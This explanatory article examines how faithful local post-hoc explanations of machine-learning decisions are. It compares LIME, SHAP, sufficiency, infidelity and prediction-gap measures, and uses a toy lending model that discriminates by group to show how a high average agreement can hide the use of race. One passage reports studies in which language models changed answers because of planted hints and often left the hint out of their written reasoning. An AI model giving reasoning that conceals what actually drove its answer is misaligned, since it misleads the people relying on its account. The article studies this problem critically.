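# Local faithfulness of post-hoc explanations, tested by changing inputs such as race

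## What is a local post-hoc explanation, and when is it faithful?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's decision that a person or program produces separately from the computation behind the decision. It is local if it concerns one decision, such as the refusal of a loan application, and should hold for that application and similar ones. It is faithful if it matches what the model actually does. Such explanations are part of explainable artificial intelligence, a field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to the people who build the models, use them or are affected by them. Employers, courts and lenders use these models, and US law requires lenders to give reasons when they reject an applicant.

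A model here is a function whose input is a list of features and whose output is a decision, or a score that determines the decision. For a loan, the features might include income, debts and years in the current job. Usually a training program produces the function by adjusting the model's internal numbers, sometimes billions of them, until the outputs fit a set of past cases. The builders can then look up any of those numbers and run the model on any input, and still be unable to explain why it refused a particular person.

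Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a black box if its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if its owner keeps the function secret. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts consult on bail and parole, is secret and takes more than 130 factors as input. Rudin reports that three short rules based only on a person's age and number of past crimes predict rearrest equally well. Anyone can read these rules and see which one applied, so the model needs no separate explanation. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin advises building models like this instead of explaining black boxes.

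Readability comes in degrees, though. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, point out that a person can take in a small tree whole, and then has a global explanation, one that covers every decision the model makes. A large tree is too big for that, but a reader can still follow the questions that led to one decision, which gives a local explanation. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that no family of models is readable by nature, because a weighted sum over thousands of features may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. People can also be wrong about which models are readable. Researchers once took attention weights, the numbers a language-processing network uses to weight the words in its input, for a built-in explanation,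 but later experiments cast doubt on that. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, conclude that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" should be verified like any other.

### Four forms of explanation

Post-hoc explanations are attractive because a developer can use the most accurate model available and explain it afterwards, without changing it. They come in several forms. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a model that predicts flu for a patient who sneezes, has a headache and reports no fatigue. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the lack of fatigue counts against it. Here are four ways of explaining that prediction, with made-up numbers.

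| Form | Explanation of the prediction "flu" |
|---|---|
| Attribution | Sneezing +0.4, headache +0.3, no fatigue −0.2 |
| Rule | If a patient sneezes and has a headache, the model predicts flu |
| Surrogate | Add 0.4 for sneezing and 0.3 for headache, subtract 0.2 for no fatigue, and predict flu if the total is above 0.25 |
| Written explanation | "The sneezing and the headache point to flu, although the patient is not tired" |

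An attribution is a score for how much each feature contributed to the decision. A surrogate is a simple model, often a weighted sum, that imitates the complex model near one input. The two look alike in the table, but *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen et al., 2022) notes that a surrogate gives an output for a new input, while a list of attributions by itself does not. For a second patient who has the headache and no fatigue but does not sneeze, the surrogate's total is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so it predicts no flu. The rule does not cover this patient. A reader of the written explanation would probably guess that the model is now less sure, but would not know whether the prediction changes. An explanation is harder to prove wrong when it is less definite about other patients.

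### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two properties that much of the earlier literature conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its output. An explanation can easily have one property without the other. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose actions and a second model put the strategy into words. The developers had trained the second model to reproduce explanations given by human players. Its explanations could therefore sound reasonable, but nothing in that training ensured that they reflected how the first model chose its actions.

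Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's reasoning. They suggest that if the explanation is unfaithful, this may be the worst possible outcome, because the judge acts on it with confidence. Lipton compares this to admissions officers who have attributed their decisions to virtues such as leadership or originality, when the stated virtue often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

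Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Showing that explanations help people work does not establish that they are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed grounds for a prediction, but picks random content words when the prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking cases and distrust the others, so their performance improves even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its predictions.

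Language models make the problem more pressing because they are good at writing fluent justifications. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can conceal a model's reliance on spurious correlations. It adds that researchers cannot observe the decision process directly and must use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and may disagree.

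Some of the disagreement starts with the definition. Papers use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" for the same property, and "what the model does" can refer either to its outputs or to the steps that produce them. Rudin gives an example in which an explanation matches the outputs but not the steps. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history and do not explicitly use race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so an explanation model with the explanation "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" could reproduce the original outputs fairly well. The explanation would still be unsound, meaning that it cites a factor that did not influence the decision. An explanation that leaves out a factor that did influence the decision is incomplete.

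Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents what the model does for a particular input. A tester can check faithfulness in this sense by changing the input, working out what the explanation implies the model will do with it, and comparing that with the model's actual output.

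### Why an explanation need only match the model nearby

Ribeiro and colleagues require an explanation to be "locally faithful", meaning that it corresponds to "how the model behaves in the vicinity of the instance being predicted". They accept that complete faithfulness is often impossible without a full description of the model. Rudin starts from nearly the same observation but is less hopeful. "Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes, because an explanation that agreed with the model in every respect would be the model, and nobody would need the original.

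They illustrate this with a picture in which a model divides a plane into two regions with a winding border, and the input to explain is a point close to that border. No straight line follows the whole border, but one can follow the short stretch next to the point quite well, so it matches the model's outputs for inputs in that area. Their method, LIME, looks for such a line by fitting a simple model to the complex model's outputs on altered copies of the input, giving the closest copies the most weight.

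Ribeiro and colleagues stress that a feature can matter to the model as a whole but not to a particular decision, or the reverse. Income might matter a great deal to lending decisions in general but make no difference to an applicant whose income is far above any cut-off. So a reader who takes a local explanation as a description of the whole model will misunderstand it, even if the explanation is good. A good local explanation may not exist if the border twists sharply beside the point, because no straight line will fit it. Ribeiro and colleagues propose estimating how well the line matches the model on the altered copies and showing the user that estimate.

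The neighbourhood is the set of inputs on which the explanation and the model have to agree, together with the weight each input carries. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) defines a local explanation as a region around the input plus a simple classifier meant to match the model inside that region. A region containing only the input itself would guarantee a perfect match, but the explanation would be uninformative because it would say nothing about how the model treats any other input.

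Dasgupta and colleagues express that commitment without any geometry. Suppose a model labels a photograph "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Then another photograph with a zebra should also get the label "savannah". If the model labels it "rainforest", the zebra was not a sufficient reason the first time. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, apply the idea to the explanations that language models write about their own answers. For them, a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. In their example, a language model assesses two patients for heart disease. The patients differ only in age, and the model gives different answers, so a faithful explanation should mention age.

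Rudin would not accept partial agreement of any kind. If one explanation in ten is wrong and users cannot tell which, they cannot trust any of them. Jacovi and Goldberg reply, in effect, that every method will fail a standard of perfection, so the standard cannot help anyone choose between methods. They would rather measure degrees of faithfulness for each task and neighbourhood. That seems right for a developer comparing methods. But Rudin's objection still applies to a person who has received one decision and one explanation, because that person cannot tell from a good average whether their explanation is wrong.

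### Protected attributes and a lending example

A protected attribute is a characteristic whose use in decisions the law restricts. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids credit discrimination based on race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, or income from public assistance (Department of Justice, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act*). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the detailed rules, allows only one of these characteristics, age, in a statistically sound credit score, and only within limits.

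Leaving race out of a model's inputs does not remove all information about it, because other features can act as proxies. A proxy carries information about a protected attribute, as a name or a postcode often does, and as age and criminal history do in Rudin's example. The CFPB's rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (April 2026) covers neutral criteria that "function as proxies for protected characteristics", but only if someone designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on those characteristics.

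Suppose a lender uses a simple, discriminatory model. Its inputs are an income score of 3, 4 or 5 and a group, A or B, which stands for a protected attribute such as race, so there are six possible cases. The model approves applicants from group A if their income score is 3 or more, and applicants from group B if their income score is 5 or more.

| Income | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | approve | refuse |
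| 4 | approve | refuse |
| 5 | approve | approve |

An applicant from group B with an income of 4 asks for a loan. The model rejects the application, and the lender gives the explanation "your income is below 5".

The sentence is true, since 4 is below 5, and plausible, since low income is an ordinary reason to refuse credit. It also gives the applicant sound advice, because the same person would get the loan with an income of 5. But if an income below 5 were enough for refusal, the model would also refuse an applicant from group A with an income of 4, and the table shows that it approves that applicant. As in the example of the zebra in the rainforest, the explanation is incomplete because it leaves out the group, which is the only difference between the two applicants.

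The lender could reasonably object that the sentence was meant to apply only to the person it was addressed to. Shanklin and colleagues argue that criteria of faithfulness conflict partly because they are based on different interpretations of what the same explanation claims. "Your income is below 5" is correct if it means only that income played a part in the refusal, but false if it means that an income below 5 is enough for a refusal.

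The wording of US lending rules does not settle the matter on its own. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on refusal notices, does not require lenders to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. Presumably it could also just say "income", and hardly any result for another applicant would contradict that. However, the commentary does require that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and it forbids leaving out any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. Changing only the applicant's group turns the refusal here into an approval, so it would be hard to argue that the group was not a principal reason.

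The stronger reading of the sentence is that an income below 5 leads to refusal and an income of 5 does not. Read this way, the sentence is right for everyone in group B but wrong for the group A applicant with the same income of 4. Whether it is locally faithful depends on whether the neighbourhood includes that applicant.

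## How is agreement with the model on nearby inputs measured?

The most direct way to measure agreement is to run the explanation and the model on the same nearby inputs and count how often their outputs differ. This requires the explanation to produce an output for each input. The lender's sentence "your income is below 5" can do this once someone turns it into the rule "approve if income is 5 or more, otherwise refuse."

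For the decision on an input x, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg write R for the region that a local explanation covers, g for its simple classifier and f for the model. The local loss is the probability that g and f disagree on a random input x′ from the region:

local loss at x = Pr( g(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in R )

The random draw follows μ, the distribution of inputs that the model receives in practice, so common inputs count for more than rare ones. (The formula in their paper has f(x) where it should have f(x′). As printed, it compares the explanation's output for each neighbour with the model's decision on the original applicant, but their description in words makes the intended comparison clear.) The agreement rate is one minus the local loss, or the share of inputs in the neighbourhood on which the explanation and the model give the same output. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023),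 in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, call this share the F-score. For models that output a number, they count two outputs as agreeing if the difference is less than an amount the user chooses.

Suppose all six cases in the lending example are equally common. The income rule reproduces all three of the model's decisions in group B, but it refuses the group A applicants with incomes of 3 and 4, whom the model approves. Here are the local losses of the income rule and a rival rule that uses only the group, for three regions.

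| Rule offered as explanation | Region: the applicant alone | Region: group B | Region: all six cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve if income is 5 or more | 0/1 | 0/3 | 2/6 |
| Approve if group A | 0/1 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

For the same model and rules, the income rule is the better explanation if the region is group B and the worse one if the region is the whole population. Everyone in group B has the same group value, so leaving group out of a rule doesn't lower its agreement with the model there, and a test confined to group B cannot detect the lender's discrimination. The choice of region therefore determines whether the score can reflect the model's use of the protected attribute.

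### The size of the region

Both rules score perfectly on the applicant alone, and so would "refuse everyone", because the region contains nobody else on whom they could fail. To expose this kind of empty success, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg report a second quantity, the local mass, which is the probability that a random input falls in the region:

local mass at x = Pr( x′ is in R )

In the lending example, the local mass is 1/6 for the applicant alone, 1/2 for group B and 1 for all six cases. A larger mass is not always better, because an explanation that covered every input would have to replace the model. But a low loss means little without knowing the mass. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) addresses the same problem in terms of what a user learns, and concludes that common local explanations are uninformative unless the user can assume that the model is fairly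 simple or stable.

Sometimes no explanation can have both a low loss and a large region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a case in which the inputs lie on three nested spheres in a space with d features. The model gives one label to the middle sphere and the opposite label to the other two. Each explanation must be a ball-shaped region with a linear classifier, which is roughly the form that gradient-based explanations take. They prove that, for any input on the outer sphere, either the local loss is at least 1/6 or the local mass is at most 3^(1−d). That limit is about one input in 20,000 with 10 features and one in a billion with 20. They chose the spacing of the spheres to get this result, so it does not show that explanations of lending models face the same trade-off, though they suspect that explanations of image classifiers often do. Tiny regions also make explanations harder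 for an outside auditor to check, because the auditor needs more cases to find any that fall inside them.

The loss depends on the makeup of the population as much as on the region. If group A is nine tenths of applicants, and incomes are evenly spread within each group, the income rule's loss over all six cases rises from 2/6 to 0.6. If group A is one tenth, the loss falls to about 0.07. A lender could then report 93% agreement for an explanation that is wrong for two in three applicants from group A.

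It is also unclear how much attention readers pay to such a number. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues showed 22 doctors and 22 computer science students explanations of classifiers for butterfly images and chest X-rays. Each explanation came with an F-score that the researchers had set very high or very low. Participants who knew the subject based their trust in the model on whether the highlighted regions matched what they knew, whatever the F-score. Those who did not tended to rely on the F-score, though not all of the results for this group were statistically significant.

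So far the loss concerns one explanation. To judge a method that explains every decision, one could average the local loss over all inputs, but an average hides how the errors are spread. Suppose one method gives perfect explanations to 90% of applicants and explanations with a loss of 0.5 to the rest, while another has a loss of 0.05 for everyone. Both average 0.05. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg instead ask the user to pick a threshold γ for the worst local loss they would tolerate, and then count the explanations that reach it:

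explainability loss = Pr( local loss at x ≥ γ )

When γ is 0.1, the method that fails a tenth of applicants has an explainability loss of 0.1, and the other method has a loss of 0. This loss better reflects Rudin's complaint about the one explanation in ten that is wrong.

The explainability loss can also be 0 when the explanations hide the lender's discrimination. Suppose the lender explains decisions in group B with the income rule and decisions in group A with the rule "approve everyone", using each group as the region for its rule. Every local loss is then 0, and each region holds half the population, so the local mass doesn't reveal the problem either. An applicant who saw both the rule and its region would notice at once that the groups face different rules, but a refusal notice that reads only "your income is below 5" omits the region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that a low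 loss is necessary for trust but not sufficient, because a provider's explanations can match the model closely and still mislead people in other ways.

### Consistency and sufficiency

Many explanations come without a region or a classifier. Dasgupta and colleagues propose two measures that need less. Write e(x) for the explanation that input x receives. Consistency asks whether inputs with the same explanation also get the same decision. Sufficiency asks whether the decision is the same for all inputs to which the explanation applies, even if some of them received a different explanation:

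consistency at x = Pr( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x) )

sufficiency at x = Pr( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) applies to x′ )

As before, x′ is a random input from the distribution μ. Averaging either measure over all x gives a score for the whole system. The earlier example of the zebra in the rainforest is a failure of sufficiency. Consistency is more about trying to work out the decision from the explanation alone.

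In the lending example, the model refuses two applicants, who are in group B and have incomes of 3 and 4. Both receive the explanation "your income is below 5". Everyone who receives this explanation is refused, so its consistency is 1. But it is also true of two applicants in group A, and the model approves both. The model therefore refuses only two of the four applicants with incomes below 5, so the explanation's sufficiency is 2/4.

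Consistency cannot detect this, because approved applicants never receive a reason for refusal. Any reason that the lender gives only to refused applicants has a consistency of 1, even "you applied on a weekday". Sufficiency is a better test of refusal notices because it also counts people who share the stated reason but got a different decision. The same two group A applicants account for the income rule's loss of 2/6. The fractions differ because the rule also predicts approval at an income of 5, while the sentence does not cover those cases.

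Dasgupta and colleagues worked out how several common methods perform on these measures. A decision tree fitted to the model's outputs can serve as a post-hoc explanation. An Anchors explanation is a rule giving ranges of feature values within which the model should mostly make the same decision. SHAP attributes the model's output to its features using a formula from game theory for dividing a gain among players. Gradients measure how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly.

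| Method | Consistency | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree fitted to the model | Depends on how well the tree matches the model | Equal to consistency |
| Anchors | Varies | Equal to the rule's precision, which Anchors already reports |
| SHAP | Always 1 | Unclear which other inputs an explanation applies to |
| LIME | Can be below 1 | Unclear, as for SHAP |
| Gradients | Can be below 1 unless the explanation also gives the constant term | Unclear, as for SHAP |

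SHAP is perfectly consistent because its scores for one input always add up to the model's output minus a constant, so two inputs with identical scores must have the same output. A reader cannot use this consistency to predict what the model would do if the applicant's income or group were different. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg could not fit SHAP into their own framework because it is not clear what region or local classifier its scores describe.

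For Anchors, precision trades off against coverage, much as local loss does against local mass. In an example from Dasgupta and colleagues, a model predicts that a 38-year-old farm worker in Adult, a standard census dataset, earns at most $50,000. A loose rule covers 7,438 people in the test data, and the model makes the same prediction for 95% of them. A stricter rule reaches 98% but covers only 1,690 people.

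Highlighting every word of a text takes this to the extreme. Dasgupta and colleagues compared several ways of choosing words to explain how a classifier labeled movie reviews. Highlighting the word with the largest weight in the classifier had an estimated sufficiency of 0.71, and always highlighting the first word had 0.48. Highlighting all the words is perfectly sufficient by definition, because no other review contains exactly the same text. But the researchers estimated its sufficiency as 0, because they gave no credit to explanations that never apply to a second case. This seems right, since nobody can test such an explanation.

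Both measures depend on μ, so the same explanations can be faithful in one population and not in another. Dasgupta and colleagues note that an explanation of an animal recogniser might safely ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. They also split the Adult test records into two populations, one with mostly lower earners and one with more higher earners, and measured the consistency of four explanation methods on the same model in each. Anchors did best in the first population, with a consistency of 0.934, and SHAP did best in the second, with 0.885. In the lending example, the sufficiency of "your income is below 5" would be 0.9 if a tenth of the applicants belonged to group A, and 0.1 if nine tenths did. A lender would therefore have to retest its explanations if the mix of applicants changed.

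### Infidelity

Because attributions alone give no output for a new input, a tester has to settle what the scores predict before checking them. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, read the scores as rates of change. If income has a score of 0.4, lowering income by 1 should lower the model's output by 0.4. Their measure, infidelity, is the average squared error of such predictions:

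infidelity = average of ( φ·I − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )²

φ is the list of scores, and I is the list of amounts that the tester subtracts from the features. φ·I multiplies each score by the change in its feature and adds up the results, which gives the predicted fall in the output. The square bracket holds the actual fall. The average runs over whatever changes the tester chooses to make, and lower is better.

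This can be applied to the refused applicant by coding the output as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and the group as 1 for A and 0 for B. One attribution gives income a score of 1 and the group a score of 0. Another gives both a score of 1. The table shows how much the output rises after each of three possible changes, and the rise each attribution predicts.

| Change to the applicant | Actual rise | Predicted by "income only" | Predicted by "income and group" |
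|---|---|---|---|
| Income from 4 to 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Group from B to A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both at once | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A tester who changes only the group finds an infidelity of 1 for "income only" and 0 for "income and group". A tester who always changes both features finds the reverse, and would conclude that the attribution that leaves out the group is the faithful one. If changing the group, changing the income and changing both are equally likely, both attributions have an infidelity of 1/3. The best attribution then gives each feature a score of 2/3, which lowers infidelity to 1/9, but its prediction is still off by 1/3 for each of the three changes. No pair of scores can predict all three correctly, because the model approves anyone in group A and anyone with an income of 5, so either change is enough on its own and the second adds nothing.

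Yeh and colleagues prove in general that which explanation has the lowest infidelity depends on how the tester changes the input. If the tester changes one feature at a time by a vanishingly small amount, the best explanation is the gradient. If the tester sets one feature at a time to zero, the best is occlusion, which scores each feature by how far the output falls without it. If the tester removes random groups of features in a particular way, the best explanation is the set of scores that SHAP computes. So low infidelity is partly a sign that the explanation method is based on the same kind of change the tester chose.

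Their experiments on images of handwritten digits show this too. When they tested explanations by removing square patches, the explanation they had designed for that test had an infidelity of 0.46, against 1.20 for SHAP. SHAP had the lowest infidelity when they removed pixels the way it assumes.

Infidelity can still be useful if the changes to the input fit the question. Yeh and colleagues trained one model to recognise birds and frogs from a picture and another to do it from the caption beside the picture. They then asked 16 people to work out from explanations whether a model was using the picture or the caption. People were right 88% of the time with the explanation that minimised infidelity, compared with 47% to 53% with three standard methods. That explanation was based on altering either the left or the right half of the image. One half held the picture and the other held the caption,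 so the changes in effect tested which of them the model was using. Someone who wants to know whether a lender uses race could likewise include changes of race.

Yeh and colleagues also measure max-sensitivity, the most that an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. People tend to want this to be low, since similar applicants should get similar explanations. But max-sensitivity alone does not measure agreement with the model, because an explanation that is identical for every input scores 0 whatever the model does.

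### Prediction gaps

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, a software package for comparing explanation methods, make weaker demands on an attribution. They use only the order of the features. If the highest-ranked features really matter, disturbing them should change the output a lot, and disturbing the others should change it little. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) is the average size of the change after adding a little random noise to the top k features:

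PGI = average of | f(x) − f(x′) |, where x′ is x with noise on the top k features

The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) uses the same formula, but with noise on all the other features. A faithful explanation should have a high PGI and a low PGU. Agarwal and colleagues combine the results for all values of k to avoid choosing one.

Unlike infidelity, these measures don't use the size or sign of the scores once the features are ranked. An explanation in which a higher income hurts applicants would get the same PGI as one in which it helps them, if both rank income first.

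On Adult, with a simple model, logistic regression, PGI was 0.126 for LIME, 0.124 for gradients, 0.062 for SHAP and 0.043 for random scores. On HELOC, a dataset about home equity loans, SHAP got 0.045, barely above the 0.039 for random scores, while LIME and gradients both got 0.076. SHAP's low PGI probably reflects, at least in part, a mismatch between SHAP and the test, so these results don't by themselves show that SHAP is unfaithful. The test adds small amounts of noise around the applicant's actual values, which is close to what gradients describe, whereas SHAP compares those values with an average. If the applicant has an average value for a feature, its SHAP score will be near zero even when the model is very sensitive to it, and noise on that feature will still move the output.

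*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) lists three assumptions behind explanations that rely on altered inputs, which also matter for these tests. The tester must be able to run the model on new inputs, the model must treat artificial inputs as it treats real ones, and its output should vary continuously and usually change when a few features change.

The lending model violates the last assumption. Adding a little noise to an income of 4 leaves it below 5, so the model still refuses the applicant, and a ranking that puts income first has a PGI of 0. The group is either A or B, so it cannot change by a small amount. The tester could instead replace a feature with a random value from the table. Replacing income with 3, 4 or 5 at random changes the decision one time in three, and replacing the group with A or B at random changes it one time in two. If only the top-ranked feature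 counts as important, PGI is 1/2 for an explanation that ranks the group first and 1/3 for one that ranks income first. These larger changes reveal the importance of the group, but they also take the test further from the original applicant.

### When the measures disagree

Shanklin and colleagues compare eight measures of faithfulness and find that they differ in which inputs they compare, what they count as success and how they combine the results. Infidelity measures how well scores predict changes in the output. PGI measures whether the named features matter. Other measures keep only the named features and test whether the model still gives the same answer. One of these is also called "sufficiency", but it removes parts of a single input, whereas Dasgupta and colleagues look at other inputs to which the explanation applies. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, single-input sufficiency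 and a measure based on deleting the named features can each rank two explanations in the opposite order from the others.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that, in practice, the method one measure ranks highest is often the one another ranks lowest. It recommends publishing the results of several measures along with their disagreements. Rankings can also change under a single measure. Tests that delete features must replace them with something, such as noise or plausible values, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of methods depends heavily on that choice.

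Features that work together are a common cause of disagreement. In a credit example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only if both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each on its own. A SHAP-type method splits the 4 equally, 2 to each feature, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason on the notice. Changing one feature at a time also fails when either of two problems is enough to trigger the same penalty, because removing one leaves the penalty in place and the method attributes no effect to either.

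Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, argue that explanation methods disagree for a similar reason. They show that eight popular methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and several based on gradients, all fit a simple model to the complex one. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure error. They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem, under which an explanation with a small error throughout one neighbourhood always has a large error somewhere in another. The size of that error depends on the model, but it is at least as large as the worst error that the best simple model would make over all inputs. If an explanation can reproduce the model exactly, this minimum is zero and the theorem places no limit on the explanation.

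The theorem is less damaging than it may sound, because the proof builds a neighbourhood around one input where the explanation fails, and that neighbourhood may not matter to anyone. For example, an explanation of a loan decision does not have to hold for applicants with negative ages. With a protected attribute, though, the neighbourhood where the explanation fails is an ordinary one. In the lending example, it only has to include group A.

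Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile until someone specifies the neighbourhood. They leave open who should specify it and on what grounds. Shanklin and colleagues suggest that the purpose of the explanation can sometimes determine the choice. A refusal notice should tell applicants where they fell short, so it makes sense to compare them with people who only just qualified. One method in the official commentary on US lending rules compares the applicant with those at or slightly above the passing score. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo instead illustrated their procedure for choosing reasons with a much stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature, although the procedure also allows a closer comparison.

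In the lending example, the refused applicant is in group B with an income of 4, and this advice still leaves two possible comparisons. The model approves someone who differs only in having an income of 5, and someone who differs only in being in group A. The comparison within group B is more useful for helping applicants qualify, because people can sometimes raise their income. But Shanklin and colleagues point out that Congress also wanted these notices to discourage discrimination by making lenders state the real basis of their decisions. A test that serves that purpose has to include the approved applicant from group A.

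## What does changing race reveal that average agreement does not?

A flip test changes one applicant's protected attribute, leaves every other feature alone, and checks whether the explanation still matches the model. For the refused applicant in group B with an income of 4, the steps are:

1. Copy the application and change the group from B to A.
2. Work out what the explanation implies about the copy, and write that down.
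3. Run the model on the copy.
4. Compare the model's decision with the written prediction.

The lender's rule, "approve if income is 5 or more, otherwise refuse", implies a refusal, because the copy still has an income of 4. The model approves the copy, so the rule fails the test.

In *Fairness Testing*, Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) automated every part of this procedure except the explanation. Their program, Themis, generates inputs for a piece of software, changes a characteristic such as race, and counts how often the output changes. It needs no record of correct decisions because it only compares the software's outputs with each other. Themis tests the model, so Step 2 is needed to test an explanation.

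Step 2 does not always produce a prediction. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) describes an observer who has seen an input, the output and the explanation, and tries to infer the model's output on another input. If the observer cannot infer it, the paper records ⊥ instead of a prediction. If "your income is below 5" is taken to mean only that income played a part, the result is ⊥ and there is no prediction to compare with the model's output. Since a vague explanation may never fail, a tester should count the ⊥ results as well as the failures. Writing the prediction down first also stops the tester from choosing a convenient reading afterwards.

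### Four possible results

The explanation either cites the group as a reason or omits it, and the flip either changes the decision or leaves it the same.

| | Decision changes | Decision stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation omits the group | The explanation is incomplete | No fault found for this applicant |
| Explanation cites the group | The explanation is right that the group mattered | Unsettled, because the group may still be a genuine reason |

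The test is most conclusive when an explanation omits the group and changing the group changes the decision. If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, and two inputs differ only in the group, then any difference in the decisions must come from the group. An explanation that leaves the group out is therefore incomplete, though not necessarily unsound, since the refused applicant's income also counted.

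*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) urges similar caution about the reasoning that language models write out. The study added hints to test questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and examined cases where the model switched to that answer. Other researchers had called the reasoning unfaithful if it never mentioned the hint. But when the reasoning was sampled 16 times, one small model mentioned the professor at least once in close to 90% of cases, so many of the omissions looked like incompleteness rather than unfaithfulness. Extra samples made little difference for hints in metadata or visual markers. A loan applicant, however, receives only one letter, so it doesn't help them if the lender's model would have mentioned the group in other samples.

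A denial is worse than an omission because a letter that adds "we did not consider your group" implies that the flip will change nothing, and the flip proves it wrong. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) counts a factor as mentioned when a model dismisses it as "not a factor", but not when the model merely repeats it from the application. That makes sense for finding influences that a reader of the reasoning would never notice, but a flip test should record false denials separately so that they aren't counted as honest citations.

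When an explanation cites the applicant's group and changing the group changes the decision, the explanation is right that the group mattered but may be wrong about other things. For example, "We refuse everyone in group B" would pass this test even though the model approves group B applicants with an income of 5.

Suppose instead that the explanation cites the group, but changing the group doesn't change the decision. A group A applicant with an income of 5 gets a loan, and the lender explains, "you are in group A". Moving this applicant to group B doesn't change the decision, because an income of 5 is enough for approval in either group. But being in group A is also enough for approval at any income in the table. The decision is overdetermined, because either ground would be enough without the other.

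Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, work out the logic of this for models with only yes-or-no features. They define a sufficient reason as a minimal set of the applicant's characteristics that guarantees the decision whatever the other characteristics are. In their example, a college admits applicants who have good grades and meet at least one other condition, which can be passing the entrance exam, being male, or coming from a rich hometown. Sex and hometown are protected characteristics. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. There are therefore two sufficient reasons for admitting her, grades with the exam and grades with the hometown, and changing her hometown does not change the decision.

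Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features can change it, and prove two results:

- A decision is biased exactly when every one of its sufficient reasons includes a protected feature.
- A model makes at least one biased decision exactly when some decision, biased or not, has a sufficient reason that includes a protected feature.

Lisa's admission is therefore unbiased, but it shows that the model is biased against someone. Nancy and Heather both have good grades and failed the exam, but the college admits only Heather, who comes from a rich hometown. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) gives the general rule that if some but not all of the sufficient reasons include protected features, the decision is unbiased but the classifier is biased. A tester who rejected "good grades and a rich hometown" as unsound because changing Lisa's hometown didn't change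 the decision would discard good evidence of discrimination.

To show that citing the group is unsound, a tester would have to show that the group makes no difference whatever values the other features take. The lending table has only three pairs to check, but a model with 20 other yes-or-no features has more than a million. Darwiche and Hirth's method computes the reasons without trying every pair, but it requires translating the model into a suitable logical circuit. That is possible only for some kinds of model, so testers have to sample pairs for the rest.

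### How a high average hides the failure

The income rule's agreement rate was about 93% when one applicant in ten belonged to group A. A tester who makes altered copies of the refused application gets the same figure if the copies have incomes of 3, 4 and 5 in equal numbers and nine in ten keep group B:

agreement rate = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 93.3%

Yet the rule is wrong about what happens when only the applicant's group is changed. The rival rule "approve if group A" gets this right, but its agreement rate is only 70% because it wrongly refuses the copies in group B with an income of 5. Someone who chose between the two rules by average agreement would pick the one that hides the discrimination.

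A rule that used both income and group would agree 100% of the time, which is only 6.7 percentage points better than the explanation that leaves out group. If 99 in 100 copies kept group B, the advantage would fall to 0.7 points. A method that prefers short explanations might well accept that small loss of agreement to leave out a feature, and its explanation would still wrongly predict the result of changing the applicant's group.

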